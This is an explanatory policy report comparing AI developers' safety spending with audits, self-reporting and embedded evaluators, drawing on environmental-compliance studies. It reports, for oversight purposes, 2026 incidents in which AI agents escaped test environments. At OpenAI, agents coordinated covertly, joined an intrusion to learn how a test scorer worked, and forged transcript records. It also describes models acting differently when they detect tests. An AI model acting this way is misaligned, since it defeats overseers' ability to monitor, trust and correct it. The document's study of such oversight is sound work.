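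None of this proves that OpenAI's models became less safe. The evidence about computing power comes mostly from people on one side of the dispute, and some of the reassigned researchers may have continued the same work. But if a regulator had granted OpenAI several years of leniency in 2023 because of its Superalignment team, it would have had to reconsider within a year.

### The incidents of 2026

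In 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reached computer systems outside their test environments. Anthropic reported three such cases involving Claude models in July, and METR investigated the behaviour of agents that did this at OpenAI. All four companies have large safety programmes and probably spend more on safety than most AI developers, though no audited figures confirm this.

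The incidents show that heavy spending does not guarantee that a developer can contain its own agents. They do not show that spending is useless, or that these companies are less safe than others. The same four companies received the top four grades in the Future of Life Institute's summer index, so simply comparing grades with incidents might wrongly suggest that better safety practices cause agents to escape.

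A more likely explanation is that these companies have more opportunities for incidents and more ways to discover them. They build some of the most capable agents and can afford to test them extensively. Some of the tests are dangerous, because evaluators have to let a model try to break into computers to learn whether it can. A developer that never ran such tests would avoid these incidents, but it would know less about what its model might do after release.

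The following invented figures show how a more careful developer could report more incidents.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tests in a year | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance that an agent gets out during a test | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Incidents | 5 | 2 |
| Incidents the developer notices | 4 | 1 |
| Incidents it reports | 4 | 0 |

Developer A is four times as safe per test, but a newspaper reader would see four incidents at A and none at B. A regulator should still care about the total number of incidents, because the thousands of tests that went well don't help the people whose systems were damaged. Developer A chose to run ten times as many tests as B, so it needed better containment.

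Outsiders mostly lack the information needed to correct for these differences, such as how many tests each company ran, how closely it watched them and whether it reported everything it found. They would also need comparable figures for what each company spent on containing its agents.

Even with all this information, four companies would be too few to establish a correlation. Suppose we ranked them by safety spending and by incidents per test. Four companies can be ranked in 24 orders, so the two rankings would match perfectly by chance one time in 24, or about 4% of the time. They would differ by at most one swapped pair of neighbours one time in six. One ranking would be the exact reverse of the other as often as the two matched perfectly.

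The four companies may not be four independent cases. Developers hire staff from one another and use similar methods, so one widespread mistake in designing test environments could cause incidents at several of them. All four also had at least one incident, so comparing them cannot show whether spending affects a developer's chance of having any. To find out, a regulator would need to compare them with developers that had no incidents, and check that those developers had run enough tests to find any.

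## Has compliance spending predicted better conduct in other industries?

Four AI companies are too few to show whether safety spending leads to better conduct, but researchers have much larger samples from older industries. Many chemical companies and factories joined visible compliance programmes while others stayed out, and government records show how both groups behaved afterwards. Members of a programme that nobody enforced improved no faster than other firms. Factories with outside certification did better, and so did factories that reported their own violations, at least those whose records were already clean.

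These studies measured whether firms took part in a programme, not how much they spent. Joining a programme usually costs money, so the results are indirect evidence about spending.

### A chemical-industry code without enforcement

Favourable opinion of the US chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, after several well-publicised disasters. The worst, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the industry's main trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

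Members accepted ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but the association set no limits on pollution. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for failing to follow the codes.

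King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members. They weighted each facility's toxic emissions by how poisonous the chemicals were, then compared the total with the amount expected from a facility of the same size and line of business.

Firms that polluted more than expected were more likely to join Responsible Care. After joining, members improved more slowly than nonmembers, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. In another comparison, nonmembers' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rose by about 2 points. The industry's total emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, so a regulator who looked only at the total might have credited Responsible Care with the improvement.

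The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relied only on the few firms that joined or left after the programme began. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. Emissions are only one result of good management, and the study did not test whether members had fewer accidents.

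King and Lenox think dirtier firms had more to gain from a "smoke screen". Once every member follows the same code on paper, outsiders find it harder to tell members apart, and after an accident a member can cite the code as evidence that it was not negligent. But large firms with well-known names were also more likely to join. A company like DuPont suffers when the public distrusts the whole industry, so it may sincerely want to raise standards everywhere. Membership therefore attracted both kinds of firm, as safety spending does in a pooling equilibrium.

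The industry later changed the programme. Responding to further research by Lenox, it said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). King and Lenox's results do not cover this later version.

### Certified factories and air-pollution law

ISO 14001 is an international standard for how a factory manages its effect on the environment. To get a certificate, a factory has to review its practices, decide who is responsible for them and plan how to correct problems, but it does not have to show that it pollutes less. In the standard's early years, setting up the system and having an outsider audit it cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per factory. Auditors return every year.

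*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared 151 certified facilities in the United States with 3,558 uncertified ones. All were major sources of air pollution under the Clean Air Act. The study measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which officials listed each facility as out of compliance with air-pollution rules.

On average, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and uncertified facilities 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. But facilities with middling records and frequent inspections were more likely to seek certification, so a simple comparison may hide the benefits of certification. Potoski and Prakash modelled which facilities would seek certification and used the result to correct for differences between the groups, including some they could not observe. After this correction, certification reduced the time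 out of compliance by more than 7 percentage points, or about 25 days a year.

A regulator deciding whether to require certification would want the larger number, which estimates how much certification changes a facility. The smaller number compares certified facilities with the rest, so a regulator should use it when deciding how far to trust a facility that already has a certificate. Certification seems to have improved facilities without making them much better than uncertified ones. A safety programme could likewise improve an unusually dangerous developer and still leave it no safer than its competitors.

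The larger number also depends heavily on the statistical correction. If that number is right, the certified facilities would have been out of compliance about 19% of the time without certification. Potoski and Prakash acknowledge that some of the benefit could come from other voluntary programmes, which they had no data on. The study counted any facility certified by the end of 2001, so some may have been certified partway through the two years.

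Another possibility is that inspectors relaxed once a facility was certified and so found fewer violations. The researchers controlled for inspections in 1995 and 1996, but not for inspections after certification. However, one of the nine regulators they interviewed said very few would give a certified facility an automatic pass.

In interviews, managers and regulators repeatedly said that outside audits made it harder for a firm to get the certificate and then ignore the standard. Potoski and Prakash find this plausible but did not test it directly. They also suggest that some firms break rules because they do not know about them, and that a good management system lets them find these violations before an inspector does. The same researchers report in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006) that certified facilities also pollute less on average, but this is not an independent replication.

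### Firms that reported their own violations

The US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, which began in 1995, lets a firm avoid some or all of the usual penalty for a violation if the firm audits itself regularly, finds the violation, promptly reports it and corrects it. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm. Nearly 3,500 facilities reported violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003.

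Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, argue that reporting a violation is a more costly signal than most voluntary efforts. The firm has to pay for regular audits and draws the regulator's attention to itself. A firm with worse violations to hide may not want to risk that attention.

Their working paper compared 688 facilities that reported violations with about 19,300 that did not. Each reporting facility was matched with others in the same industry that had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. The researchers then tracked inspections and abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks, for up to five years.

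After reporting, facilities had 20% fewer abnormal releases and 17% fewer inspections than matched facilities. The improvement came mainly from facilities with no violations or enforcement actions in the year they reported or the two years before.

| Change relative to similar facilities that did not report | Clean record | Earlier violations |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal releases | 23% fewer | 7% fewer, which could be chance |
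| Inspections | 23% fewer | No detectable change |

Inspectors reduced their scrutiny of firms that reported their own violations, even though the agency hadn't promised this. Some inspectors were suspicious of these firms, and one told the researchers that a facility that makes a mistake in one area is probably making mistakes in others. But inspectors seem to have compared each report with the facility's record and reduced scrutiny only when the two agreed. In the journal version, Toffel and Short (2011) conclude that firms that reported violations later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance, so the lighter treatment appeared to be warranted.

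The main weakness is that firms chose whether to report. Of two facilities with identical records, the one with the better manager may have been more likely both to report a violation and to prevent the next spill. This matters less to a regulator that only wants to know whom to inspect, because a report can be useful evidence of good management even if it causes no improvement. Firms also supplied the figures for abnormal releases. The difference in releases between facilities with clean and bad records narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance, so self-reporting may have helped some of the worse facilities too.

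Firms could also choose what to report. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared the violations that firms reported under the policy with those that the agency found through ordinary enforcement. The reported violations were typically minor, and more often concerned paperwork than emissions. If firms learn that reporting leads to fewer inspections, those with serious violations have a reason to report a trivial one. Similarly, if regulators are more lenient with developers that spend on safety, unsafe developers have a reason to spend on it too.

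### What distinguished the better programmes

Certification and self-reporting may be exceptions among voluntary programmes. Toffel and Short cite a 2008 review by Darnall and Sides, who pooled earlier results on voluntary environmental programmes and concluded that participants improved no more than other firms. Toffel and Short blame this partly on governments making programmes cheap to attract participants. The Environmental Protection Agency advertised its WasteWise programme as "free, voluntary, flexible", and firms could join by filling in a short online form. Regulators can learn almost nothing about a firm from its joining such a programme, since any firm can do so.

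The programmes differed in whether outsiders checked participants and in what happened to those that failed. The table also includes the nuclear industry, which King and Lenox contrast with Responsible Care.

| Programme | Outside checks | Sanctions for failure | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, to 1996 | None required | Expulsion, never used | Toxic emissions | No faster improvement |
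| ISO 14001 | Annual audits | Few within the programme | Time out of compliance | Better after statistical correction |
| Audit Policy | Government inspections | Ordinary penalties for violations the firm did not report | Abnormal releases | Better with a clean record |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | The institute's assessments, with a government regulator behind them | The regulator could order a shutdown | Risk of accidents | Much lower, according to the political scientist Joseph Rees |

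The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations is an industry body, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed it. The institute twice passed its assessments to the commission, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees also pointed out that the industry had few companies and that regulation limited competition between them, so the threat of a shutdown may not explain all of the institute's success.

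Outside audits are the clearest difference between ISO 14001 and Responsible Care, since neither programme punished members much. King later reached a similar view, writing in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes rely on pressure from governments or campaign groups and often use third parties to check compliance. But the two studies also measured different things. A factory can file its paperwork correctly and stay within the law without emitting less, so audits might improve legal compliance more than they reduce pollution.

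All these programmes also operated alongside laws that the government enforced. Potoski and Prakash do not claim that ISO 14001 would work as well if those laws were weaker. Legal enforcement was not enough to make Responsible Care effective, but even a well-audited programme may need it.

### How prosecutors judge a compliance programme

American prosecutors already have to decide how much credit a company deserves for its compliance efforts. When a company has broken the law, the quality of its compliance programme can affect whether they charge it, how large a fine they seek and whether they require an outside monitor. The Justice Department's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (September 2024) gives them three main questions: whether the programme is well designed, whether it has enough resources and authority, and whether it works in practice.

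A budget partly answers the second question but provides little evidence on the other two. The table gives examples of the further evidence prosecutors look for, with possible equivalents for an AI developer.

| Question | Evidence beyond the budget | Equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the programme well designed? | How the company identified its main risks, and whether it revised its rules after problems | How the developer chose which dangers to test for, and what it added after an incident |
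| Does it have resources and authority? | Requests for resources that managers refused, and deals that they stopped or changed because of compliance concerns | Refused requests for computing power, and releases that safety staff delayed |
| Does it work in practice? | Internal audits, investigations, the causes of past misconduct and how the company disciplined those responsible | Failed tests, near misses, and what the developer changed as a result |

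A regulator that asked OpenAI about refused requests could have learned of the Superalignment team's reported shortage of computing power before the company disbanded the team.

Prosecutors following the guidance also compare the technology and resources that a company gives its compliance staff with those it uses to pursue business. A regulator making the same comparison might find even a 300-person safety team under-resourced if it waits weeks for computing power that product teams get at once.

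In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued that the law reduces the liability of companies that have compliance programmes, without good evidence that the programmes reduce misconduct. She doubted that legal authorities could distinguish real programmes from fake ones. A firm can adopt a code of conduct, train its staff and open a hotline, and carry on as before. The programme then protects the firm in court and improves its reputation.

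Krawiec noted that the firm has less reason to avoid misconduct, because it expects a smaller penalty, and that it spends money on a programme that may achieve nothing. She also pointed out that lawyers and compliance consultants help to define what counts as an effective programme when the law is vague, and that they profit when firms buy more compliance services. AI safety could develop the same problem if the companies that sell evaluations also shape the standards for them.

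The current guidance partly answers her objection, because prosecutors now look for decisions that would have cost the company money, such as cancelling a profitable deal, which is far more expensive than writing a code of conduct. But the guidance is public, so companies can prepare for its questions by keeping a file of small deals that they cancelled. Still, prosecutors usually begin with known misconduct, so they can find out who noticed it, whom they told and what happened next. This is much harder to stage than a general account of the programme. An AI regulator deciding on leniency before anything has gone wrong has no such case to trace, though it could examine near misses in the same way.

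### How AI developers compare

Outside auditors can already certify AI developers under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI systems. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. As with ISO 14001, auditors examine how the organisation is managed, so a certificate does not show that a model is safe. Outside evaluators have examined some models and internal data more directly, but mostly when a developer invited them.

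Sanctions on AI developers may be small next to what the developers stand to gain. California's 2025 law on advanced AI allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to follow its own published safety framework. Anthropic spent about $1 million on computing and infrastructure every half-hour in the first half of 2026. A penalty of this size might still matter if it damaged the developer's reputation or led to closer scrutiny, but it is far weaker than the nuclear regulator's power to close a plant.

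Like nuclear power, the AI industry has few leading companies, and an accident at one could hurt them all. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each firm to leave the effort to others. With only a few leading developers, each has more reason to watch its competitors. But nuclear operators faced limited competition, whereas an AI developer that delays a model may lose customers to a rival within weeks.

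AI developers are furthest from meeting the condition of measurable outcomes. Chemical plants have to report their emissions of listed chemicals every year, which let King and Lenox weight 246 of those chemicals by toxicity and compare similar plants. There is no comparable public record of AI developers' tests and incidents.

This also limits what a regulator can learn from self-reports. When Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had gained access to real systems, it took the kind of risk that Toffel and Short consider a credible signal. But in their study, self-reporting was most informative when a facility also had a clean record, and that record came from years of government inspections. An AI developer that nobody has inspected also has a clean record, but a regulator can learn very little from it.

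A regulator could begin collecting better records before it offers any leniency. The US government's published data on chemical emissions start in 1987, three years before King and Lenox began counting firms as participants in Responsible Care, so they could see how fast members had been improving before the programme existed. If developers first reported their tests and containment failures in a common format for a few years, a regulator could later check whether those that raised their safety spending had become safer.

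## What can audits and inspections verify that spending cannot?

An auditor can check whether a developer took a specific step, such as keeping a safeguard running or testing a model before release. The developer's safety budget shows at most that it could have afforded to do so. Evidence about conduct can also distinguish safe developers from unsafe ones at little cost to either, because, unlike a costly signal, it does not have to be expensive to be informative.

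Evidence is verifiable if an outsider can check it without relying on the developer's word. The price of a $60 million safety programme won't deter an unsafe developer from copying it if looking safe is worth more than that. But a developer that switched off its monitoring in March can't buy genuine monitoring records for that month, whereas one that left it on can hand over its records for almost nothing.

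Such evidence is stronger when fewer unsafe developers could produce it, whether by forging records or by luck. In the earlier example, 95 of 100 safe developers and 50 of 100 unsafe ones spent heavily, so heavy spending raised the probability that a developer was safe from 50% to 66%. Suppose instead that 95 of the safe developers and only 5 of the unsafe ones can pass an inspection of their monitoring records. Passing then raises the probability to 95%, and failing lowers it to 5%. If forgery becomes so easy that 50 unsafe developers pass, the regulator learns no more from the inspection than from the spending.

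Records also prove only the claims they document. They might show that a developer monitored every use of a model, but the model could still be dangerous for some other reason. The regulator therefore has to work out which claims matter.

### When silence counts as bad news

If safe developers can prove their claims, a regulator can learn something from those that don't try to. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each made this argument about sellers who know the quality of their goods. In their models, a seller may stay silent but cannot get away with a false claim.

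Suppose five developers kept a safeguard running for 100%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% of the time. Each can prove its figure free of charge, and the regulator assumes that any silent developer has the average figure of all the silent ones. If all five stay silent, the regulator assumes 60% for each, so the developers at 100% and 80% do better by revealing their figures. The remaining three average 40%, so the developer at 60% reveals its figure too. The last two average 30%, so the developer at 40% does the same. The regulator can then conclude that the only silent developer left is at 20%. Economists call this *unravelling*.

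Unravelling can stop early if disclosure harms developers enough, since monitoring records may expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. If the harm to each developer is equivalent to losing 25 percentage points, the developer at 60% ends up with 35 by revealing its records and 40 by staying silent with the two worst. It therefore stays silent, and the regulator cannot tell the three apart.

The regulator also has to know that the developer has the evidence. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each level, and one of each pair never kept records. These five can't prove anything, so the two developers with records of poor results, at 40% and 20%, can stay silent and be mistaken for them. The average of the seven silent developers is about 51%, so silence is now only a weak sign of poor results. A developer that expects poor results therefore has a reason not to measure them.

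Finally, the regulator has to treat silence as suspicious and be able to check what developers claim. Developers lose their reason to disclose if the regulator gives silent ones the benefit of the doubt, and if it cannot check their claims, every developer will say that the safeguard never stopped.

Rules can partly fix this problem. If every developer must keep monitoring records, none can plausibly claim to have no evidence. Disclosure also burdens developers less if an auditor reads the records in confidence and publishes only a conclusion.

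### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) has as its main proposal that independent auditors get confidential access to AI developers and publish their conclusions. The auditors would check developers' claims and examine each company as a whole, including its security, how its managers make safety decisions, and the models it uses only internally. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how far they can rely on an audit.

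| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What an auditor could still miss | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; remote use of several versions of a model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Standard tests found no sign of a given dangerous capability | Differences between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | Already |
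| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial access to the model's workings, samples of logs, computing records, records of decisions, interviews across the company | The developer's own test results hold up, and it followed its release rules in the case examined | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and training data, safety-related internal messages, the right to examine anything | The developer has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that compromises the monitoring equipment, or collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
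| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The developer complied, even assuming that it tried hard to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Possibly late 2027 |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for all developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, and their dates for reaching them assume that significant investment begins soon.

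For a regulator worried about mimics, the important step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3. Auditors at the two lower levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness, but they assume the company is not actively deceiving them, which is what a mimic does. Passing an AAL-2 audit is therefore good evidence that a developer isn't careless, but much weaker evidence that it isn't dishonest.

Brundage and colleagues guess, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These sums are tiny next to Anthropic's spending on computing, so paying for an audit would be almost worthless as a costly signal from a company of that size. Having to give auditors access, however, could deter an unsafe developer.

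Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, and so could benefit from more demand for audits. But the paper's account of what each kind of audit would miss is unusually frank, so it is useful even to readers who discount the recommendations.

### From a budget line to checked evidence

Suppose a developer claims that a monitoring system ran whenever its staff used an unreleased model. The hypothetical budget given earlier includes $300 million for monitoring and blocking misuse. An auditor who confirms that figure knows the developer paid for monitoring, but not which models the system covered or whether anyone turned it off.

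An auditor at AAL-1 could read the system's design documents, interview the engineers who run it, and check that it blocks a dangerous action in a test. She would then know that the safeguard exists and can work, but she would still be relying on the developer's word that it was switched on outside the test.

At AAL-2, an auditor could draw a sample of jobs from the computing records and check whether each has a monitoring record. She has to start with the computing records because a job that the monitor missed won't appear in the monitoring records. She also has to choose the sample herself.

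Suppose staff ran the model a million times, and an inspector picks 300 of those runs at random and finds a monitoring record for every one. If the monitor had missed 1% of runs, she would have had only about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of finding no gaps, so she can be fairly confident that it missed less than 1%. But if it missed 0.1%, she would still have a 74% chance of finding nothing wrong. That would leave 1,000 runs without a record, which is close to the number of agents (about 1,200) that took part in the events at OpenAI that METR investigated in 2026.

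With AAL-3 access, the auditor could compare every run with its monitoring record as the run happened. She would also need to check the computing records, because a run missing from both the run records and the monitoring records would not show up as a gap. At AAL-4, she could use tamper-evident logs and checks on the chips themselves, so she would depend less on the developer's own software.

Even complete records would show only that the monitor was on. To learn whether it helped, the auditor would have to check what it flagged, who read the alerts and what they did next.

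### METR's six days at OpenAI

Outsiders obtained some evidence of this kind after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, in July 2026. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

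The agents were taking a test of hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated from one another. Some had been given impossible tasks by mistake and began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. An outsider could not have learned any of this from OpenAI's safety budget or from testing the finished model.

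OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts in all, including the agents' written reasoning, and the investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators reported the gaps, and on their last visit OpenAI supplied a much broader set. To test whether that set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

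More than 7% of the transcripts also contained false records of an agent's actions, which the agents had made with a technique for running one command while appearing to run another. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, and METR saw no agent succeed in altering the original transcripts afterwards. But auditors of AI developers have to consider that the systems under audit, as well as the company, may forge records, and should prefer logs that the agents cannot access.

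The investigators depended on OpenAI in several ways. They could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They had too much data to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the activity in the attack. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

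OpenAI also agreed the scope of the investigation. The investigators could not assess how well its safeguards worked, the extent of the security breach, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. Agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, but the investigation covered only 26 June to 13 July. It established in detail what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI's safety measures were effective, which is closer to what a regulator would need to know before offering leniency.

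### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the negotiations over the details said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what the evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

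In September, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, though Reuters reports that the details of access and reporting were still unsettled. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the design of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories but cannot veto publication, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

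METR is so far the only evaluator with these terms. Infobae describes two lower tiers, and organisations in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval before they publish.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four organisations. They have narrower access.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
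| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models | Monitoring and debugging training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers; Goodfire will also publish what it learns |

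Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff do not have "employee-like" access. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. This restores some of the logic of unravelling, because readers can draw conclusions from a refusal. OpenAI's board committee on safety will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

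Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards exist for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

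Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say that it declined. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

Access to employees matters because they know where the records are incomplete. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who, it says, had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If so, evaluators with the right to interview employees may still not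 get answers, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

### Safety cases

An evaluator with deep access can still spend months checking things that don't matter. She can use a safety case to decide what to check. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Older safety-critical industries already use them. OpenAI has proposed applying them to the training of its most advanced models, before any release, and describes the embedded assessments as a complement to safety cases.

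Apollo Research illustrates what such a case would have to contain. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to train and control it:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests did not find a tendency towards it.
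- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- The developer would detect reasoning that led to it.

Each safety claim depends on smaller claims. To show that a model never attempted subversion during internal use, the developer needs evidence that its monitor covered all internal use, that the monitor would recognise an attempt, and that somebody followed up the alerts. If the monitor missed a tenth of the runs, the claim is unsupported for those runs, however good the rest of the evidence is. A budget is not divided into claims like these, and spending more on one part of it can hide a gap in another.

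However, the developer writes its own safety case and may leave out claims it can't support. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-2 auditors to verify most or all of the case, but auditors also have to look for missing claims. OpenAI has agreed to show Transluce some of its safety-case documentation, so outsiders may soon be able to judge how much evidence these documents contain.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

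The best evidence on auditor independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations could expect to lose the client.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

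Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulate pollution, while the researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors working under new terms were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

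Some auditing firms worked for plants in both groups at the same time and reported more truthfully where the new terms changed their incentives, so dishonest individuals can't explain the false reports. The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together.

The bonus for accuracy also avoids a problem with the bounties in Bova's model, where an auditor earns nothing if her clients behave well. In Gujarat an auditor could earn the bonus by correctly reporting that a plant was clean.

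AI evaluators work under terms closer to Gujarat's old system, although several refuse payment. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and OpenAI also approves each staff member Transluce sends. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against other significant commercial ties of this kind.

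An evaluator that refuses payment is still not independent if it needs developers to invite it back. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its published evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Hugging Face report, METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that it did not want to discourage developers from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this had influenced judgement calls in drafting and redacting. Investigators who could enter without an invitation would not have to weigh what they publish against their chances of being invited back.

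Brundage and colleagues suggest disclosing financial ties, making staff wait before moving between auditors and developers, and, from AAL-3 upwards, having someone other than the audited company pay for the audit. A regulator could also copy Gujarat's repeat measurements by having a second team redo a random part of each audit. This would be harder than remeasuring smoke, because few teams have the skills and the model may have changed since the first audit.

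Random choice works less well for deciding whom to inspect. In a parallel experiment with the same regulator, Duflo and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspections of some plants and chose the extra visits at random. The plants' compliance improved only slightly, probably because the regulator's inspectors already knew which plants polluted most. An AI regulator that chooses some inspections at random should therefore keep others for following up its own suspicions.

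### Findings that expire and models that recognise tests

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because AI developers change their models, software and safeguards so often. By contrast, a factory's emissions this month are a fair guide to next month's. Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit report list the conditions on which it depends and lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. New releases and serious incidents would trigger fresh reviews. A regulator that granted a year's leniency because of one audit could be relying on a finding that is out of date.

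AI systems can also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every thousand real tasks but never in a test it detects. An auditor could run a million detectable tests, report the results accurately, and still leave the regulator wrongly believing that the model never misbehaves. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one of three reasons why testing a finished model isn't enough. The others are that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, before release, and that safety depends on a company's procedures as well as on its models.

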